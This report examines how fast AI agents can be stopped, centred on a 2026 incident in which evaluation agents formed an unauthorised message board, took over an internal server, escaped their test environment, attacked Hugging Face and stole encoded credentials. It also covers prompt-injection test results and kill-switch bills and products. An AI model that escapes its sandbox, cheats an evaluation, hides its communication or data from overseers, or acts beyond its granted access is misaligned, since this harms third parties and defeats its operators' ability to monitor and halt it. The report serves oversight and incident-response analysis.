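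OpenAI restored limited access and, by its own account, has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It does not disclose how many people or sessions used the model, so the clean period is weak evidence of how often the model might still fail.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI published that account on July 20, 2026, the day it found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an environment meant to be isolated. It had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work rather than research runs like these.

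Hugging Face's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation. The research organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

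The table combines the technical report that OpenAI published in August with Hugging Face's own accounts. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on an internal server that supplies software packages |
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator control of the package server |
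| June 27 | A monitor raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4 | Agent activity overloads the server, which fails |
| July 5 | Responders take the server offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | Hacking evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents first obtain secrets from Hugging Face's production systems |
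| July 13, 14:14 | Last action in the intrusion, after Hugging Face cuts off network access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by unknown AI agents |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data is affected |
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitor raises an alert about OpenAI's own systems |
| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs; OpenAI also starts revoking credentials that day |
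| July 20 | OpenAI reports stolen credentials to Hugging Face, which has already replaced two of them |

OpenAI detected the June compromise within 28 hours of the agents gaining administrator control. Responders correctly traced the activity to an evaluation whose agents were using the server as a message board and a route through the network, but they let the run continue for another eight days. They responded properly only after the server failed on July 4. By the following evening, they had found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken over the server.

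*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this response to July 4, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI's more detailed report puts the outage late on July 4 and the response on July 5. The responders opened an incident at 19:50, and a rebuilt server was online about five and a half hours later.

Rebuilding the server did not change the agents' behaviour, because OpenAI had trained the model mainly responsible for the later attack while the message board was available, and the model kept what it had learned. OpenAI had restored one component of the system and resumed work with another that was still faulty. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

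The repair seemed to work at first. On July 6, the rebuilt server blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses. Three failures are weak evidence. Even if the attempts were independent, they could rule out only success rates above about 63%, and they gave no evidence about methods the agents had not yet tried. Just after midnight on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet through it.

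METR reports that OpenAI started experiments that day with tens of thousands of agents. Restarting with a few hundred would have limited how many could join an attack, but faults that depend on many agents running at once, such as a message board, might not have appeared until later.

### How Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion

Hugging Face published a full timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. The IT company noze summarises it in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, including the agents' preparations outside Hugging Face:

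| Date | Actions |
|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 |
| July 10 | 1,135 |
| July 11 | 7,677 |
| July 12 | 3,892 |
| July 13 | 1,130 |

Almost 58 hours, most of them on a weekend, passed between the first theft of secrets from Hugging Face's production systems and the last action. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week" but gives no exact time.

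Several of Hugging Face's security tools picked up signs of the attack while it was under way. According to noze, the company found that its systems had not connected these signals or given them a high enough priority. An AI-assisted alert-sorting system eventually connected them. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

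METR found that many agents' runs ended early on July 12, and its investigators don't know why. The fall in activity after July 11 therefore does not show that Hugging Face was already stopping the agents. If the runs had continued, there could have been far more activity before Hugging Face cut off access.

Revoking the stolen credentials was difficult because Hugging Face first had to find out which ones the agents had taken. The agents had encoded much of the data they sent, so an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators later recovered by decoding the data. Revoking only the credentials found in the first search would have left the other three-quarters usable. Hugging Face also began replacing credentials as a precaution, which does not require a complete list of what was stolen.

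Commercial AI models slowed the investigation because the providers' safety filters blocked Hugging Face's requests to analyze the attackers' commands. The filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model, which it could run on its own machines, and says it did in hours what would usually take days. Having such a model ready beforehand could shorten the time between an alert and a decision.

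### OpenAI's response on July 19 and 20

OpenAI began stopping the runs six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, too late to prevent any of the harm already recorded there. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. Even an instant stop command would have made no difference while nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack.

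The July 19 alert concerned a different part of the incident, in which agents had been acting against OpenAI's own systems since July 9. A monitor flagged unusual requests involving the package server, and responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later. OpenAI's timeline lists eight events in between, most of them further advances by the agents. The agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account.

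OpenAI does not disclose when the agents' last action took effect, so the stopping time is unknown. Responders deleted the new administrator account at 00:55 on July 20, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs. Early that day, they also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and closed 311 storage areas used as message boards. The report does not say whether any agent used these accounts or storage areas after 17:37.

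On July 19, agents running on another internal model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to create a new administrator credential, so revoking the existing credentials would not have been enough. The operator also has to revoke the means of making credentials and find any copies that a previous group of agents left behind.

OpenAI realised what had happened when it contacted Hugging Face on July 20 about credentials its responders had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had disclosed on July 16 that it had revoked and replaced the credentials it knew about, which confirms the order of events.

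Shutting down the models took longer. OpenAI says that by July 23, staff had reported that every workload using that family of internal models was shut down. But even within one company, the list of what had to stop was incomplete. Staff then found another copy that was receiving little traffic, and shut it down on July 29.

### OpenAI's new limits on response time

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding worrying activity in a model's reasoning or actions. If the responding teams cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI's report says people are to make this decision, and that the company is still building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* instead describes the pause as automatic.

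These limits would have mattered on July 19, when the first of eight recorded events happened 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. A pause within an hour of the alert would have come before all eight, assuming it took effect immediately. An hour is still a long time during a fast attack. On July 11, agents took an average of about 320 actions an hour.

The new rule might have made an even bigger difference on June 27, if it had applied to that type of alert. Responders correctly identified the activity but judged that it did not require a stop. If pausing had been the default, the same finding would have stopped the evaluation.

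OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans at length, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if the people who received it had acted on it. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or check the claims in OpenAI's report, so most of the timings for July 19 come from OpenAI alone.

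In August, OpenAI went beyond the evaluations and paused training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. According to its later account, *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest run restarted on August 28. Work resumed in stages this time, and the delay was much longer than in July, when OpenAI responded on the 5th and restarted on the 7th.

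### Knight Capital, 2012

Ordinary software can also do damage faster than its operators can diagnose it. On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital placed millions of unintended trades within 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

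Knight had updated a program that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. According to Feldman's summary of the legal case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician failed to copy the new code to one server and nobody checked the work. The old code still on that server was supposed to stop sending small orders once they added up to the customer's order. Knight had moved the part that kept count and never retested the code, so the server kept sending them.

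*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a rollback that spread a fault from one server to all eight. While trying to find the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had received it correctly. Incoming orders carried a setting intended for the new code, but the old code on those servers treated it as an instruction to start the faulty function.

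Testing the rollback before the release could have revealed this conflict. During the incident, cutting off the program's access to the market would have been safer than changing its code, because staff could have done it without first knowing the cause.

Nothing capped the number of orders each server could send, so the losses were large even though only a small share of the servers was faulty. A canary on one server in eight would have had the same weakness. In announcing a $12 million settlement, the SEC (2013) faulted Knight for lacking adequate safeguards and failing to review its controls properly.

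Before the market opened, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 automated e-mails that referred to the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them, so they did not shorten detection.

### Two later cases

In a case reported on September 10, 2026, an AI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal on June 18, but this came to light only in August, at least 44 days later.

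OpenAI acted on a smaller sign of trouble later that month. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access and sent a query to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI stopped the affected run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. This was the opposite of the June 27 decision, and it also stopped runs where OpenAI had reported no fault. The dates alone do not show how long the stop took.

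### Where the time went

The table compares the cases for which at least some dates are public, along with OpenAI's long-running model.

| Case | Harm began | Someone noticed | Operator acted | Longest known delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| OpenAI's package server | June 26 | June 27 | July 5 | Decision, 8 days |
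| Attack on Hugging Face, as seen by Hugging Face | July 11 | By July 13 | By July 13 | Probably detection, at most 58 hours |
| Attack on Hugging Face, as seen by OpenAI | July 11 | July 20 | After the attack had ended | Detection, about 9 days |
| Attack on OpenAI's own systems | July 9 | July 19 | July 19 | Detection, about 10 days |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | August | Not disclosed | Detection, at least 44 days |
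| Knight Capital | August 1, 2012 | Within 45 minutes | Within 45 minutes | Probably decision, while staff looked for the cause |

Wherever the dates allow a comparison, detecting the problem or deciding to stop the system took the most time. We don't know how fast the technical stops were, because nobody published the time of the last effect. In the July 19 response, for example, the stop could have taken minutes or hours, but even several hours would have been short compared with the ten days that passed before the alert.

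The two attacks on Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems also show why one organisation can have several detection times for the same agents. OpenAI had seen the message board in May and the compromised server in June, but did not connect either to the larger danger. OpenAI looks quick to detect and slow to decide if detection is dated from the first alert, but slow to detect if it is dated from when OpenAI understood that its agents had attacked another company. An incident report should therefore give both times.

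These cases are a biased sample, because incidents become public mainly when they cause serious harm, which is more likely when nobody notices them for a long time. A company that detects an error in 10 seconds and stops it in another 5 may never write a report. Such incidents could easily be common, and in this example the technical stop takes a third of the total time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release.

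In some of these cases, the operator could have acted safely without understanding the cause. Knight's staff needed to know only that the firm was sending unintended orders. OpenAI's responders in June knew that agents were using a server in a forbidden way. Deciding in advance which observations require a stop would have removed most of the delay in both cases, though it would also have produced more false alarms. It would not have helped with the Medicare portal, where operators had no observation to act on for at least six weeks.

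### Releasing Anthropic's browser agent and GPT-6 Astra in stages

Anthropic released its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, in stages because web pages can contain hidden instructions. The agent can click, type and fill in forms. Anthropic began in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to its most expensive individual plan. It opened the agent to everyone on that plan in November and to its other paying customers in December.

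When Anthropic announced the first stage, it published results from 123 simulated attacks. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. Anthropic said it needed real users because its own tests could not reproduce the variety of ordinary browsing. The published figures come from tests run before the release, so they don't cover what happened with the 1,000 users.

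For GPT-6 Astra, much of the important evidence also came before the release. In August 2026, OpenAI said preliminary results suggested the model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. It confirmed that rating on September 1. On September 3, it began giving a limited set of organisations access to the model and said ChatGPT subscribers would get access over the coming days.

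OpenAI staged what the model could do as well as who could use it. The widely available version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the full abilities. Ordinary use gives no evidence about the withheld abilities, just as a canary without a refund tool gives no evidence about how the agent would handle refunds. Relaxing the restrictions would therefore require a new stage, even for long-standing customers.

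A rollout that expands over a few days would probably miss slower problems like those above. The message board appeared in May and led to an attack on another company in July, and the access to the Medicare portal went unnoticed for at least six weeks.

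## What do laws, official guidance and products provide?

OpenAI chose its own response limits after the July attack. Laws, bills and official guidance are clearer about who needs a way to stop an AI system than about how quickly the system must stop.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that human overseers can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Article 14 sets no time limit for the halt. Other articles require providers to test high-risk systems, but not to measure how long a stop takes.

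The words "safe state" could matter a great deal for agents, because an abrupt stop can leave a job half done. The article leaves unclear whether queued work must also stop.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The company in the customer-records example would probably not have to comply even then, because editing customers' addresses is not a listed use.

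### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their own models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026.

The bill applies to AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. A company has to comply if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

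Each company would need the technical ability to stop running the model, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The bill leaves these milder measures to the department's discretion, although Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* presents some of them as firm requirements. The bill calls them a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which refers to the gradual withdrawal of a system, not its gradual release.

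The department could order a company to act once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include sabotaging a shutdown, hiding actions from a monitor, and pursuing a goal the developer did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The company would operate the controls itself, and an appeal would not suspend the order.

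The company would have to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had carried out the order, but the bill gives no deadline in minutes or hours. Fines for disobeying an order could reach $20 million for each day of violation, so they would differ little between a stop that takes one minute and one that takes six hours. After the company confirmed the stop, officials would check compliance through audits, records or inspections. The bill does not require a shutdown test before an emergency, but the department would have to publish voluntary shutdown standards, which could recommend one.

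The bill also does not define when a stop is complete. Suppose the model provider had stopped running the customer-records agent's model at 09:25:30, when the engineer withdrew the credential. The agent could not have made any new calls, but the queued edit would still have reached the database at 09:26:10. The company's other 950 sessions would also have stopped if they used the same model.

Rep. Ted Lieu cited AI models' unauthorised hacks of other companies when he urged Congress to pass the bill this year (interview quoted in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But the bill might not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ends when an agent escapes the test environment,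 since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. The bill might also not have applied because the agents ran on internal models, and its definition of a covered company refers to technology that the company offers to others.

Even if the bill had applied, an order to OpenAI would have come too late, because the company discovered its part in the attack only after the attack had ended.

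### Two other US bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, says his AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects.

Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. Paul argued that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this because it could cause further delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name on September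 24.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is mainly for organisations that use agents, not for those that build models. As Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) explains, it directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to publish standards and guidelines. Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) lists what they would cover:

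- keeping a continuous inventory of every agent on an organisation's systems
- verifying who built and who operates each agent
- monitoring agents in real time, including for prompt injection and data theft
- allowing, denying or revoking an agent's access and actions "at any time"

Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. The phrase "at any time" covers when a person may revoke access, but not how long the revocation takes to work. NIST could fill that gap by specifying when to start and stop measuring the delay.

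| | Who must be able to stop what | Time limit | Test of the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it | None | None specific to the stop |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies must be able to stop their own models | Confirmation "as soon as practicable" after an order | Audit after an order |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Sellers of advanced AI models must give them a kill switch | None in Kennedy's summary | None in Kennedy's summary |
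| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal agencies and contractors must be able to revoke their agents' access | None in the sponsors' summary | None in the sponsors' summary |

Article 14, the AI Kill Switch Act and the sponsors' summaries of the other two bills don't mention releasing a new system in stages. A company could comply with a shutdown rule and still move all its work to a new version on the first day.

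None of the three bills had become law by the end of September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on the Senate's AI bills and quoted Senator Mark Warner's explanation: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

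### California, the United Kingdom and existing law

In 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order asking experts to recommend AI safeguards. An opinion article in Gulf News reports that the recommendations are to include emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks of whether the shutoffs work. Recommendations alone don't bind companies, but independent checks in advance would remedy a weakness of the AI Kill Switch Act, which could leave a company's shutdown untested until the first emergency.

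The same article summarises guidance that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in August 2026. The centre advises that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, and that operators may also need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

Cutting off an agent's model stops it from choosing another step, but programs it has already started can keep running. Restricting the network keeps those programs from reaching other systems. Hugging Face ended the July intrusion by cutting off network access. It could not shut down the agents, which were running at OpenAI. The centre also recommends giving agents access only to what their tasks need and watching for attempts to gain more, which leaves less to stop.

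Existing law may already require some way to revoke an agent's authority. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue from general principles of negligence that a responsible director could not approve an agent without one. Published incidents have made this kind of harm foreseeable, and a court weighs the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm it would prevent. A company could not excuse itself by saying that nobody had predicted exactly what the agent would do. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own system for registering agents and revoking their authority, so they have a reason to stress the need for revocation.

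A lawsuit may soon test what counts as an adequate safeguard. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The alleged duty is broader than being able to shut a system down, but a ruling could still give AI companies a reason to measure their stopping times, even if Congress passes no legislation.

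### Commercial kill switches

Several vendors already sell controls for stopping agents. CrowdStrike says its AI Kill Switch lets an authorised administrator stop a running agent, prevent it from launching again and cut off its access to the company network. DQ Channels reports two limits. The product stops agents at a gateway but cannot yet stop them on an endpoint, such as an employee's laptop, though this is planned. The block on relaunching applies only to the machine or group of machines the administrator selects.

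Based on that description, an agent on a laptop might keep running after the stop. It would lose access to the company network, but it could still change files on the laptop. A copy on a machine outside the selected group could also start.

JetStream Security says its switch can stop one agent without affecting the others because each agent has its own access rights, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*. This would help the customer-records company, which wants to keep 950 healthy sessions running. But it depends on each agent using only its own credentials, which the PocketOS agent did not do.

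JetStream also says its shutdowns are reversible and that it records each action with a timestamp. In promoting the product, it says the EU AI Act "now requires" a way to halt high-risk systems safely, although that duty does not begin until December 2027.

Nvidia launched Sentry on September 28, 2026. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes it as hardware-level protection that monitors agents and quarantines those that go outside their boundaries. Blycha and colleagues cite an agent safety platform that Nvidia announced the same day. The platform confines each agent to an isolated environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave.

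One of the worries IT Brew raises is that an agent able to escape its limits might also turn off its kill switch. Separate hardware is a sensible answer, because an agent that took over its own computer would not automatically control the device watching it. But a quarantine for agents that cross a boundary would not catch one that does harm while staying within its limits, as the faulty customer-records agent did when it wrote wrong addresses with a tool it was allowed to use.

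None of these articles gives a stopping time for any of the three products or cites an independent measurement of one. A buyer would need to run its own trials and ask each vendor what happens to work the agent has already queued.

Many organisations seem not to have run such trials. ITPro reports that a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. Some of these organisations may have a working switch that they haven't tested.

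### The debate over mandatory kill switches

Supporters of a legal requirement want AI companies to be able to show that they can halt their systems. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a safeguard against systems that can cause catastrophic harm. Darren Guccione, the chief executive of Keeper Security, told ITPro that a requirement would set an emergency baseline for developers. He also expects it to shift trust from vendors' claims to controls that organisations can verify. That second benefit depends on testing the kill switch in advance, because otherwise organisations have only the vendor's claim that it works until the first emergency.

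Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, thinks detection is the harder problem. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, he compares a kill switch to a brake that "doesn’t tell you when to press it." An operator has to know in time which agent to stop. The incidents of 2026 support his view, since days or weeks passed before anyone tried to stop the agents. This is a reason to require monitoring as well as a switch. The Stop Rogue AI Act would include monitoring in its standards. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but this requirement would not help them detect incidents sooner.

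Other critics doubt that a switch could reach every copy of a model. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compared a universal switch to shutting down the internet globally. They are right about models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot control copies on other people's machines.

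The objection is weaker against the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require a company to stop only its own system. Lieu, too, spoke of closed-weight models, which developers keep on servers they control. Such a switch would still have covered the models behind the July attack, but it could not stop someone from running a downloaded model for the same purpose. To guard against that, Rebholz recommends that organisations control their own agents and defend their systems against other people's agents.

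It is also unclear who should be allowed to press the switch. IT Brew asks whether the decision belongs to the vendor or to the customer's chief information officer when AI is part of business software. Kennedy would leave it to the developer, while Lieu and Moran would let the government order the developer to act. In CrowdStrike's product, the customer's administrator decides.

These powers can coexist because they stop different things. The customer-records company can withdraw its own agent's credential without asking anyone, and only the model's provider can stop the model for all customers. The more people a stop affects, the stronger the case for requiring evidence or a second approval before using it. Either requirement makes the decision slower, so it makes most sense when a narrower stop is already in place. The Gulf News article recommends deciding in advance who can stop an agent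 and who can approve its restart.

A sudden halt can harm people who depend on the service. The AI Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold partly addresses Paul's objection because a small maker of prescription software would not have to build a switch. But if that software used a covered model, it would fail when the provider shut the model down. Guccione expects smaller companies to suffer most because they are more likely to depend on a single model. The bill would require the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. The bill's milder measures could also keep part of a service running.

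Operators can reduce the damage by stopping as little as possible. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, advises them to list their agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent workload its own identity, so that staff can revoke one without revoking the rest. If a fault affected only the agents that issue refunds, the others could keep answering customers. This works only when the operator knows where the fault is. If it might be in a model that all the groups share, the operator may have to stop every group until it finds out.

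The other common recommendation is to plan a fallback. Guccione recommends recording which provider each business process relies on and preparing an alternative for the most important processes, and Gary Barlet of Illumio advises against depending on a single provider. But an emergency switch to another model is a full release of a new version, with no canary stage. If the customer-records company had never used the replacement on real requests, it could exchange a known fault for an unknown one in all 1,000 sessions at once. It could avoid this by giving the fallback a small share of ordinary work beforehand, or by having staff handle only urgent edits until the replacement had passed its own canary.
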